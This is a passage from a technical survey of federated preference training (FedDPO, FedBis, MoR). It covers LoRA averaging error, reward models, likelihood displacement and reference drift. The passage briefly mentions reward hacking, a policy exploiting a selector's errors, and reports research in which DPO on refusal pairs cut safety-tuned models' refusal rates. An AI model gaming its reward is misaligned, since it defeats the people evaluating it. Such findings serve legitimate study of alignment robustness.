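An adapter has two small matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of the frozen matrix W. The server averages the clients' B matrices and their A matrices separately, but the product of the two averages is generally not the average of the clients' products. For example, suppose that B and A are single numbers and that two clients have equal weight. One client has B = 1 and A = 1, and the other has B = 3 and A = 3. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. But B and A each average 2, so the shared model gets 2 × 2 = 4 rather than 5.

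*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) explains the difference by multiplying out the averages. The result contains each client's own product, at a reduced weight, and products of one client's B with another client's A. In the example, the clients' own products contribute 2.5 and the mixed products 1.5. The paper calls the mixed products "chimeric" because no client trained the two matrices together.

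The size of the error has an exact formula. If B̄ and Ā are the weighted averages, then

Σ p_k B_k A_k − B̄ Ā = Σ p_k (B_k − B̄)(A_k − Ā).

The error is an average of products of two deviations, so it is zero if all clients have the same A or all have the same B. It is small when both deviations are small. If the two clients' matrices differed from the average by 1% instead of 50%, the error would be about 0.01% of the product. In FedDPO, every client starts the round from the same adapter, so the deviations come only from that round's local steps. The error is likely to be largest when clients take many steps, use a high learning rate or have conflicting preferences. It may still matter over a long run, and according to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over rounds and slows convergence.

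Papers on this problem, including *PreLort* (2026), often treat the average of the products as the ideal, which is debatable. When each client takes one plain gradient step, averaging A and B separately gives exactly the adapter that a developer would get from one LoRA step on the pooled data, while averaging the products gives a slightly different one. After several local steps, neither average reproduces pooled training. A better reason for averaging the products is that the product determines how each client's model behaves, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, a client with B = 1 and A = 1 has the same model as a client with B = −1 and A = −1, but averaging their matrices separately makes both A and B zero, which erases what both clients learned.

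### Remedies for the averaging error

The formula suggests keeping one of the two matrices the same for every client. FFA-LoRA does this by fixing A at its random starting values and training only B. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that this removes the error and halves communication. But the adapter can then express fewer changes to the model, and *Fed-SB* (2025) reports that FFA-LoRA does worse than ordinary LoRA even when one developer has all the data.

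*Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) proves in a simplified linear model that a poor choice of the fixed A leaves a loss that training B cannot remove. It therefore optimises the two matrices in turn. When all clients train only B in one round and only A in the next, each average is exact and neither matrix stays fixed permanently.

FedEx-LoRA lets clients train both matrices and corrects the error afterwards. The server calculates the difference between the average of the products and the product of the averages, and each client adds it to its base model. *FedMomentum* (2026) criticises the method for sending full-size matrices in place of small ones. For the 64 matrices that Ye and colleagues adapted, full-size corrections would take about 2.1 GB per round at 16 bits, or 256 times the size of the adapter. Compressing the corrections makes them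 smaller, but *Fed-SB* points out that the traffic then grows in proportion to the number of clients.

Because FedEx-LoRA changes the base model, switching off the adapter no longer gives the original reference policy that DPO needs. Clients would have to keep a separate copy of the original base model, subtract all past corrections or use reference log-probabilities stored before training. The same problem arises in a version of federated LoRA that *FraQ* (2026) describes, in which clients merge the shared adapter into the base weights after each round and start a new one.

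A server can instead average the products and then find the closest product of two small matrices. It needs the second step because the average of N products of rank r can have rank up to N × r, too large for the original adapter. The server usually does this with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size, and keeps the r largest. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) used this method with a medical image model. The retained components held 94.6% of the average update's singular-value energy, a measure of how much of the update they capture. This is encouraging, but clients with different preferences may agree less than clients that read similar X-rays.

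The server doesn't need to decompose the full matrix, which *FedFit* (2026) describes as computationally prohibitive for large models. The average of two rank-8 products has rank at most 16, so the server can do most of the computation on much smaller matrices, and *FraQ* computes the shortened average in such a compact form. Another drawback of the decomposition is that the server sends back two matrices that may look quite different from those a client was training, even if their product is close. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) describes this as a tension between accurate averaging and continuity in the clients' matrices. It also discusses FedRot-LoRA, which rotates each client's matrices into better agreement before averaging them. In the example with B and A both 1 or both −1, flipping the second client's signs would remove the error.

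The newest proposals change the adapter. *CFLoRA* makes separate averaging exact with a selection mask that all clients share, and *FedFit* uses a different set of parameters and a training schedule that make the error either zero or easy to correct. For FedDPO, training B and A alternately is probably the easiest remedy to adopt. It requires no decomposition, it leaves the base model available as the reference policy, and clients upload only the matrix they have just trained.

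### Federated DPO without a server

Clients can also train together without a server. In the decentralised version that Jiang calls DecDPO, each client keeps its own model and exchanges parameters directly with a few neighbours. In each iteration, client i computes the DPO gradient g_i at its current parameters θ_i, averages its parameters with its neighbours' and then takes the gradient step:

θ_i ← Σ_j W_ij θ_j − η g_i.

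W_ij is the weight that client i gives to client j, and it is zero if the two are not connected. The weights are symmetric, and each client's weights sum to 1, so mixing leaves the average over all clients unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested five clients in a ring, where each client mixes its own model (weight 0.5) with its two neighbours' models (weight 0.25 each). Suppose a parameter is 0.20 at one client and 0.10 at the other four. After one round of mixing alone, it is 0.15 at the first client, 0.125 at each neighbour and 0.10 at the remaining two. The average remains 0.12, but information takes two rounds to reach the far side of the ring. A server would have given all five clients 0.12 after one round.

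Jiang also defines the objective differently, as the plain average of the clients' losses, so a client with 1,000 pairs counts as much as a client with 3,000. This gives small clients more influence than in FedDPO, but each of their pairs counts more than a pair at a large client. The amount of data each client sends depends on how many neighbours it has. With adapters of the original size, each client in a ring would send about 16.8 MB per iteration, and an iteration of Jiang's algorithm includes only one gradient step. Clients can take more local steps between exchanges, but their models can then diverge further. Averaging LoRA matrices separately causes the same error as it does on a server.

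Without a server, the federation no longer depends on one machine, but it also loses the party that would normally check updates, exclude a malicious client and take responsibility for the finished model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a small group of auditing nodes a more practical target than a system with no central authority. The organisations that Kuo and colleagues studied all trusted a single party to coordinate their training, so they had little reason to do without a server.

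## What does a federation gain and lose by leaving out the reward model?

A federation that used RLHF would first have to train a reward model. Each client would fit a copy to its own preference pairs, and the server would average the copies over many communication rounds. The reward model would then score new responses throughout policy training. PPO usually needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which divides the credit for a response's overall score among its tokens, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains. A FedDPO client needs only the policy and the reference policy, which share their base weights.

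Ye and colleagues chose DPO because they considered two-stage training tedious, especially in a federation, and RLHF unstable. Instability matters more in a federation because debugging or restarting a run involves many clients.

Both arguments are strongest if the clients take part in the reinforcement learning. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, FedRLHF, in which each client keeps its own feedback and reward function and the server combines the clients' policies. But a server that has a reward model can also train the policy by itself. The clients then take part in only one stage, as in FedDPO, and the server can restart a failed policy run without them.

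### The cost of the extra stage

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), clients trained a model that picks the better of two responses, and the server then used that model to train the policy.

Wu and colleagues' clients trained for 500 rounds, against 100 in the original FedDPO experiments, but the difference in each client's workload was smaller than this suggests. On one task the server chose 5 of 53 clients for each round, so a client took part in about 47 rounds on average. In FedDPO, with two of five clients per round, the average was 40. Wu and colleagues had clients take 30 local steps per round instead of 10, which adds up to about 1,400 steps per client against 400, with the same batch size. However, the model the clients trained could be much smaller than the policy; one with 0.5 billion parameters helped to train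 a policy with 7 billion. DPO therefore removes a stage of training on the server but doesn't necessarily reduce the clients' work.

With FedDPO, trying a different β means repeating the federated training, because β is part of each client's loss. Moving to a new base model also means repeating it. A server with a reward model can make either change without involving the clients. A poor choice of β may not reduce accuracy much, though. In *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a personalised form of federated DPO, average accuracy ranged only from 85.5% to 87.2% as β varied from 0.01 to 0.5.

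Stability is a greater concern when clients run reinforcement learning locally. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) examines this with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt and so needs no value model. Within a single round, clients differed widely in the average and spread of their rewards, which biases each client's estimate of how good a response is. In the same experiments, local training left more than 96% of the parameters unchanged, which suggests a way to reduce traffic.

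*Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents a method for devices with little memory. Clients estimate how to update the policy by trying small random changes to it, without computing gradients in the usual way. The method did better than RLHF with FedAvg on four simulated control tasks, but these tasks are very different from training a chat model.

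### DPO and PPO in the same federation

Zhu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO, combining each with FedAvg and with four personalised federated algorithms. They used models that are small by current standards. Most of their runs used DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, and they repeated one test with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion.

One dataset, IMDB, contains pairs of continuations of film reviews, with the positive one preferred. To make the clients differ, Zhu and colleagues sorted the pairs from easiest to hardest, based on how far a reward score separated the two responses, and gave each client a consecutive slice. Another dataset contrasts secure with insecure code, and they divided it among clients by programming language. In the cross-domain test, each of three clients held a different dataset: WebGPT (long answers to questions), PyDPO (Python code) or UltraFeedback.

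The measure was preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the trained policy gave the preferred response a higher log-probability than the dispreferred one. The table shows the results with FedAvg, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Model | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 3 clients | DistilGPT2 | 80.70% | 82.73% |
| IMDB, 10 clients | DistilGPT2 | 70.89% | 76.45% |
| Code, 3 clients | DistilGPT2 | 91.40% | 93.49% |
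| Code, 11 clients | DistilGPT2 | 78.32% | 84.09% |
| Three domains, 3 clients | DistilGPT2 | 63.98% | 68.30% |
| Three domains, 3 clients | TinyLlama | 69.84% | 72.40% |

DPO beat PPO in every test, and also with each of the personalised algorithms. With the larger model, its lead across the three domains fell from 4.3 percentage points to 2.6.

These results do not show that DPO is better than federated RLHF, because no client trained a reward model. The PPO runs used a frozen, off-the-shelf reward model whose training data included WebGPT comparisons but none of the clients' other datasets. DPO learned from the clients' own labels, while PPO learned from that model's scores. Whenever the scores contradicted a client's label, PPO pushed the policy away from the response the test would count as correct. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues also used what they call a "simplified offline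 variant" of PPO. It scored the stored pairs and never sampled new responses, so it gave up the main advantage of reinforcement learning.

The measure also favours DPO because it is close to DPO's training objective. PPO is meant to make the policy write responses that score well, but the test did not examine anything the policies wrote. On WebGPT, DistilGPT2 reached 52.9% with DPO and 47.9% with PPO, where guessing would give 50%. A fairer comparison would train the reward model on the clients' pairs, let PPO sample new responses, and ask people to judge both policies' responses.

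### Training a judge across clients

The case for a reward model is that it can get more use out of each preference pair than DPO can. Once trained, it can score any number of new responses, including those from a policy that did not exist when the client gave their preference. The server can reuse it for several policies and do the compute-intensive training on its own hardware.

Wu and colleagues' method, FedBis, relies on all of this. Its scorer is a binary selector, a language model that takes a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B". Each client trains the selector on its own pairs, showing each pair in both orders so that the selector does not learn to favour a position. The server averages the clients' LoRA adapters with FedAvg. After the last round, it takes prompts of its own, generates several responses to each with the policy, and uses the selector to choose the better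 response in every possible pair. It then trains the policy on these new pairs with DPO, so DPO runs on the server and the clients train the selector instead of the policy.

Wu and colleagues argue that a selector needs much less computation than an ordinary reward model, which has to process the two responses separately. But the selector still processes both responses, so it only avoids processing the prompt a second time. That helps when the prompt is a whole Reddit post and the responses are summaries of at most 50 words, but much less when a short question has two long answers. Training on both orders of the responses also doubles the number of examples. Using a small selector is probably a more reliable way to save computation.

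According to Wu and colleagues, a single selector has two weaknesses. Clients may disagree, and the policy may learn to exploit the selector's errors, so that its responses win more comparisons without improving (reward hacking). Their second method, FedBiscuit, therefore trains three or five selectors. Each first trains for 50 rounds with randomly chosen clients. Every client then tests all the selectors on its own held-out pairs and reports the losses. The server assigns clients to the selectors that fit them best, while keeping the groups equal in size, and repeats the assignment every 50 or 100 rounds. The server labels new pairs by a vote among the selectors.

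Wu and colleagues tested these methods on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions. For summaries, they divided 92,858 preference pairs among 53 clients according to the worker who labelled them, and an automated judge compared the trained policy's summaries with human ones. For questions, they divided 260,814 pairs among 200 simulated clients, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won. For FedBis and FedBiscuit, it shows the best configuration in each column.

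| Method | Summaries, Gemma-2B | Summaries, LLaMA-2-7B | Questions, Gemma-2B | Questions, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.27 | 76.79 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| FedDPO | 49.03 | 77.02 | 3.28 | 4.98 |
| FedBis | 86.69 | 91.87 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| FedBiscuit | 83.81 | 91.32 | 4.14 | 5.63 |

The advantage over FedDPO is large on summaries. Wu and colleagues write that all their baselines lost at least 20% there, but FedDPO with LLaMA-2-7B ended very slightly above the untrained policy. The differences are small on questions. Most of these figures have an uncertainty of about 0.3 points, so the gap between 4.98 and 5.63 is weak evidence, particularly since 5.63 is the best of several configurations.

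The most likely explanation for the large gain, and the one Wu and colleagues suggest, is that FedBis trained on the policy's own outputs, while FedDPO trained on stored texts by other writers. FedBis also had 42,782 additional prompts for the summarisation task. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the selector. In the deployment Wu and colleagues envisage, clients would choose between two responses from the model itself, so FedDPO would also learn from the model's own outputs, at least at first, and its disadvantage might shrink.

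Using several selectors (FedBiscuit) didn't always work better than using one (FedBis). FedBis usually did better on summaries, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the labellers having met regularly to agree on standards. On question answering, FedBiscuit did better with LLaMA-2-7B and worse with Gemma-2B. Larger selectors weren't reliably better either. The best summariser based on Gemma-2B learned from the smallest selector, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

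### Predicting the preferences of a group

A scorer can also represent differences between clients instead of learning one common standard. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained a preference predictor on Pew Research Center opinion surveys, treating each population group as a client. The predictor uses a group's distribution of answers to a few questions to predict how that group would answer others. It can therefore adapt to a group that took no part in the training. FedDPO produces one policy and has no comparable way to adapt it to a new client without further training.

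Srewa and colleagues trained on 60% of the groups and tested on the rest. They report that the federated predictor matched the unseen groups' answers about 4% better than a centrally trained one, with nearly equal accuracy across groups. They also claim 46% faster convergence, but that figure compares 634 communication rounds with 1,180 passes through the data in central training. Each round included six local passes, so the federated clients made about 3,800 passes, more than three times as many as central training.

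*PluralLLM* proposed its predictor as a reward model for RLHF or a source of labels for DPO, but did not train a language model with it. *APPA* (2026) describes a way to do so. The server's policy answers a set of questions, and the server sends the answers to the groups. Each group scores them with a frozen PluralLLM predictor, and the server combines the scores into the reward for PPO. Multiple-choice surveys are an easier place to start than open-ended text because each question has only a few possible answers to score.

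### Leaving the reward models with the clients

*Federated Agent Optimization* warns that a single evaluator for the whole federation "may be wrong for every client". *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* considers a compromise in which clients train reward models together and then fine-tune their own copies.

In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each client train its own reward model and keep it. Their method, MoR, is for models that answer questions about images. The clients use FedAvg only to train a small router, which chooses the client that should score each response. During policy training, the server's model writes several responses to public prompts. The router sends each response to one client, which returns a score, and the server updates the policy with GRPO. Clients rescale their scores by their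 own average and spread, so that a reward model that tends to give high scores does not count for more than one that tends to give low scores. In an earlier version, clients uploaded their reward models to the server, so they share considerably less in the current one.

The router initially learns to identify the client whose data a response resembles. It does not directly learn whose judgement is most accurate, and it has no principled way to choose between two clients who receive similar prompts and prefer opposite answers. During policy training, it continues to learn from whether the policy's objective improves. The printed formula for this feedback gives 1 when the objective fails to improve and 0 when it improves, which is the reverse of what the text implies, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

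In a test with three clients on multiple-choice questions about images, MoR raised average accuracy on the clients' own kinds of question from 76.4% to 80.0%. Two cruder ways of combining the reward models lowered it, to 69.7% when their parameters were averaged with FedAvg and to 62.7% when their scores were averaged. MoR itself reached only 62.1% when clients did not rescale their scores. A learned scorer can therefore leave the policy worse than no further training if the scores are poor or not comparable. Lu and colleagues did not include DPO in the comparison, so the results do not show whether MoR would beat FedDPO.

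Clients in MoR have to answer queries throughout policy training, which suits organisations with permanent servers better than phones. Lu and colleagues found that MoR could use more bandwidth than averaging LoRA adapters, mainly because the server sends images. Text would need far less, since one 8.4 MB adapter contains as much data as roughly 4,000 prompts with UltraFeedback-length responses, at about four characters per token. *Federated Agent Optimization* suggests an arrangement that needs even less communication. A language model at the server drafts a reward function or a written marking scheme, and each client checks the draft against its private records and returns only the resulting scores.

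### How well the implicit reward generalises

DPO also produces a scorer, since the trained policy defines an implicit reward for any response. If this implicit reward were as good as an explicit reward model, a federation could run FedDPO and then use the trained policy to label new responses on the server, so it would lose little by not training a separate reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this with pooled data in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each picked the preferred response. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than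 90% of the time. Across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. It did worse both when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

A developer who wants only the policy never uses the implicit reward as a scorer, so this gap does not necessarily mean worse responses. Lin and colleagues tested the effect on responses more directly. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, had it write new responses, labelled these with either the explicit or the implicit scorer, and trained it again. The first round of DPO raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more iterations raised it to 13.9% with the explicit scorer but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. This is consistent with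 the success of FedBis, which also uses a separately trained scorer to label new responses. Federations are likely to meet such shifts from the training data often, because a scorer trained on lawyers' and doctors' pairs may have to judge answers to quite different questions.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the implicit reward with an explicit reward model to find out why the implicit one does worse. The two can use the same data, loss and language model, and differ only in how they calculate the reward. An explicit model applies one extra layer to the language model's internal representation of the text, while the implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Razin and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that the implicit reward relies more on superficial features of those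 tokens. After training on a response that says to blot a stain with cold water, it may give less credit to the same advice in other words.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a policy is not flexible enough to represent the true rewards, the policy DPO produces depends on which responses the pairs compare. In the paper's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has a single parameter, which can raise the implicit reward of A only by lowering that of B. If most pairs compare A with C, DPO raises A's implicit reward because people prefer A to C, and the best response, B, becomes less likely. If the three responses started out equally likely, RLHF with the correct rewards would move the parameter the other way, because shifting probability from A to B increases the average reward.

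The effect should be much weaker in a real policy, which has millions of parameters, although a small LoRA adapter limits what the policy can learn. A developer with pooled data could at least count the comparisons and rebalance them. In FedDPO the pairs stay with the clients, and a client with many pairs gets a large weight regardless of which responses it compared.

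## How does the reference policy preserve instruction-following?

FedDPO starts from a model that already follows instructions. The clients' preference pairs cover only a small part of what that model can do, so training on them could damage its other abilities. Ye and colleagues expect the reference policy to preserve instruction-following by limiting how far the local models deviate. The reference policy is an instruction-tuned model that stays frozen for the whole run, and every client compares its own model's probabilities with those of this same model.

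The argument is sound for the policy that DPO would reach in theory, but much weaker for the policy that clients get after a few hundred steps on stored pairs. Ye and colleagues did not test the argument, and they report no value for β and no run with a different reference policy.

### What the optimal policy keeps

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. For any two responses to the same prompt, this means that

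π_r(y₁ | x) / π_r(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. The table applies this to four possible responses to the question about the wine stain, with β = 0.1.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
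| Four short steps | 0.1 | 30% | 48.3% |
| The same advice in two sentences | 0.1 | 10% | 16.1% |
| A long paragraph on the chemistry of wine | 0 | 59.9% | 35.5% |
| A list of quiz questions about laundry | 0 | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The short steps remain three times as likely as the two sentences, and the quiz questions remain about 600 times less likely than the paragraph. A base model produces continuations like the quiz questions, and instruction tuning made them rare. The rewards in this example don't keep them rare, since the quiz questions score as well as the paragraph. If the reference policy had given all four responses the same probability, the optimal policy would produce quiz questions 13% of the time. Annotators don't have to teach the model again to answer the question, because the formula carries that information over from the reference policy.

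Under the formula, the trained policy also inherits the reference policy's faults. Ye and colleagues used an uncensored model as their reference policy, which had been tuned to follow instructions but not trained in human values. Such a model is likely to comply with harmful requests, and the trained policy remains likely to do so until the preference pairs supply enough reward against it.

### What β changes

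β fixes how much reward it takes to overturn the reference policy's probabilities. For the quiz questions to become as likely as the paragraph, their reward would have to be higher by β × log 599, which is 0.64 when β is 0.1 and 3.2 when β is 0.5. With a very large β, the optimal policy is almost the same as the reference policy. With a very small one, it almost always produces the response with the highest reward, however unlikely that response was before.

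In DPO, the same annotations can lead to very different models depending on β, which determines how much people's choices change the responses' probabilities. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, the ideal margin is about 1. The margin is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so this difference should be about 10 when β is 0.1 and about 2 when β is 0.5. A difference of 10 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 22,000, while a difference of 2 multiplies them by about 7.

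The penalty in RLHF applies to responses that the policy itself generates, and its gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. DPO's gradient has no such term, and the reference policy appears in it only through the weight σ(−h), which shrinks as a pair's margin grows. The reference policy can therefore reduce a pair's gradient, but only other pairs can contribute a gradient in the opposite direction.

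The reference policy also has little influence early in training. When the policy starts as a copy of it, h is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the reference policy and β are. The gradient is also proportional to β, but AdamW rescales gradients, which largely cancels this factor. In a short run, β may therefore have little effect until the margins are large enough to make the weights differ between pairs. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found that a 50-fold range of β changed preference accuracy by less than two percentage points.

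### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can be the same for a policy that has improved on a pair and one that has moved away from both responses. Log-ratios of −4 for the preferred response and −9 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3. But in the first case, the preferred response is about 55 times less likely than under the reference policy, and the lost probability has gone to responses that no annotator compared.

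*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that, in general, losses of this kind keep the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to its reference value, but don't keep either probability close to its own reference value. Many different policies therefore fit the pairs equally well, and the loss doesn't favour the optimal policy in the wine example over one that produces mostly quiz questions.

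In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during such training. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To find out whether displacement needs a complicated cause, they trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in runs that each used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. In every configuration, the preferred answer's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points at some stage of training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

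This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its internal state, and each token also has a list. A token's score is found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list has two numbers, with (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, −1). The scores then change in proportion to −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most, because the lists for "No" and "Never" are similar enough that moving away from "Never" also lowers the score of "No".

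For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states over both responses in a pair. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between sets. Training on low-scoring sets made the preferred responses more likely, while training on high-scoring sets made them less likely, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict these drops.

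Their test on refusals bears most directly on what the reference policy preserves. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe prompts, and had each model write two responses to each prompt. They labelled refusals as preferred and trained with DPO. The share of training prompts that Llama refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs resembled "No" against "Never". Neither the reference policy in the DPO loss nor training on the models' own responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, prevented the drop in refusals.

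Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction-following, which suggests that likelihood displacement is often benign there. An ordinary prompt has many acceptable answers that can absorb the probability the preferred answer loses. The danger is greatest when the acceptable answers resemble each other and the alternative is harmful, as with refusals. A federation that trains for harmlessness should therefore be careful with pairs in which both responses are refusals.

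Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. A client could compute the scores with one pass over its own data, but at 5% a client with 500 pairs would keep only 25. Ye and colleagues also point out that a threshold for selecting data is hard to choose when no party can see the whole dataset. If each client kept its own lowest-scoring 5%, a client whose pairs nearly all had high similarity scores would still contribute unsuitable ones.

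Adding an instruction-tuning term to the loss is easier in a federation because each client can compute it without using the others' data. The term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. It also prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised refusal rates more. Clients can check for displacement with almost no extra computation because DPO already computes the log-ratio of every preferred response. If each client reported its average log-ratio to the server, a clearly negative value would be a sign of displacement, even while the loss was falling.

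A larger β should also help. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that process images and text, recommends a substantial penalty to keep preferred responses from losing probability. A margin of 0.5 requires a difference of 5 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1 but only 1 when β is 0.5, so the policy needs to change less. But a larger β does not control the direction of the change. Log-ratios of −4 and −5 would give the same margin when β is 0.5, even though both responses would be less likely than under the reference policy.

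### When every label agrees

If the recorded labels for a pair are unanimous, its ideal margin is infinite whatever the value of β, so the restraint disappears in the limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* describes this as overfitting to the preferences at the expense of the KL penalty, the problem that motivated IPO.

RLHF is less exposed to this because a trained reward model gives finite scores, so the separate penalty can still keep the policy within a finite distance of the reference policy.

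With a finite number of steps, β still affects how soon a pair stops having much influence. The weight of a pair falls to 0.01 when its margin reaches about 4.6. By then, the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 9,800 at β = 0.5 and about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1. In practice, therefore, β limits the departure from the reference policy only in combination with the length of training.

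The original FedDPO runs were short in this sense, because the clients processed only 64,000 pairs in total. They saw each of UltraFeedback's roughly 62,000 pairs about once on average, and most of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs were never used. Training therefore had little opportunity to push any unanimously labelled pair to an extreme. The risk would be greater in a federation of small clients that trained on the same few hundred pairs many times.

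### Other restraints on the model

Something other than the reference policy may explain why a model still follows instructions after FedDPO. Training starts from the instruction-tuned model, and Ye and colleagues trained only a small adapter for 1,000 steps with a decreasing learning rate. These conditions would limit how much the model changes even if the loss had no reference policy. An experiment to isolate the reference policy's effect would have to change only the reference policy or β.

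FedProx adds another restraint, which is easy to confuse with the reference policy because both penalise distance from an earlier model. It adds

(μ/2) × ‖θ − θ_t‖²

to the client's loss. Here θ_t is the shared adapter at the start of round t, the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of parameters, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Ye and colleagues used μ = 0.01.

FedProx penalises the distance between a client's parameters and those of the current shared model, which changes every round. If a parameter moves by 0.01 in the same direction each round, it will be 1.0 from its initial value after 100 rounds, but each round's penalty applies only to the latest 0.01. FedProx therefore restrains client drift within a round but does not limit how far the shared model eventually moves from the instruction-tuned model. DPO's log-ratios compare the model's output probabilities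 with those of the frozen instruction-tuned model, so they measure the total change since the start of the run.

Distance between parameters is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Adapters with quite different matrices can produce the same model, and so identical log-ratios, yet the distance FedProx penalises would be large. FedProx has the advantage of covering every trained parameter, and these affect the model's responses to all prompts, whereas the DPO loss compares probabilities only for the stored pairs. A penalty on the size of the product BA would also have this wide coverage, and it would measure change from a fixed starting point, the instruction-tuned model, which is unchanged when BA is zero.

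FedProx can also restrain useful learning. In the harmlessness experiment, the initial model refused about 16% of harmful requests. FedAvg raised this to 39%, but FedProx only to 19%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the penalty slowed learning. This is plausible, but they report results only for μ = 0.01, the value they chose after tuning.

### Reference drift

The protection that a frozen reference policy offers, limited as it is, assumes that all clients use the same one. Jiang and colleagues, in their position paper, call the divergence that results from different reference policies reference drift. If clients i and j evaluate the same policy, their implicit rewards for a response differ by

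β log(π_ref,j(y | x) / π_ref,i(y | x)).

The policy cancels out of this expression, so the difference depends only on the two reference policies and is zero when they are identical.

Different reference policies can give clients conflicting targets even when their annotators agree. Suppose that, at both clients, 73% of annotators prefer response A to response B. With β = 0.1, each client's loss is lowest when the log-odds of A over B are 10 higher than under its own reference policy. If the log-odds under the two reference policies differ by 4, the clients train towards log-odds that also differ by 4.

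Jiang and colleagues use a different example, which does not establish their point. Two clients have opposite preferences about the same pair and slightly different reference policies, and their gradients cancel when the server averages them. They claim that a common reference policy would prevent this. But if the policy starts at a common reference policy, both clients' weights are 0.5 and their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The gradients still cancel if the clients count equally, because the clients disagree about the pair.

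A single frozen reference policy for all clients rules out reference drift by definition. Software that wrongly reloads the reference policy every round need not cause drift either, because all the clients in that round load the same shared adapter, so their reference policy changes over time but is the same for all of them. Drift between clients can occur if a client keeps the reference policy from the last round it joined while others load a newer one, or if it does further instruction tuning on its own data before the federation starts. Clients that compress the base model to different numerical precisions would also have slightly different reference policies.

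Jiang and colleagues expect the problem to be worse without a server, since no party can then broadcast a common reference policy. This applies only to reference policies that change during training, because clients can all download the same frozen model beforehand even without a server.

### Resetting the reference policy

Jiang and colleagues' remedy for federated DPO is the Synchronized Reference Update. After a set number of rounds, the server sends out the current shared model, and all clients adopt it as their new reference policy. This gives every client the same reference policy, but it removes the fixed comparison with the instruction-tuned model, which was the reason for having a reference policy.

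A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378. After a reset, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the margin returns to 0 and the weight to 0.5. The pair then pushes the model further in the same direction. If this happens ten times, the difference between the log-ratios, measured from the original model, grows to 50. With a frozen reference policy, the margin would by then be 5 and the weight only 0.007. With resets, the weight returns to 0.5, about 75 times as much.

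The effect on the optimal policy has a simple form. If clients train to the optimum before each reset and the rewards stay the same, each cycle multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After n cycles, the policy is

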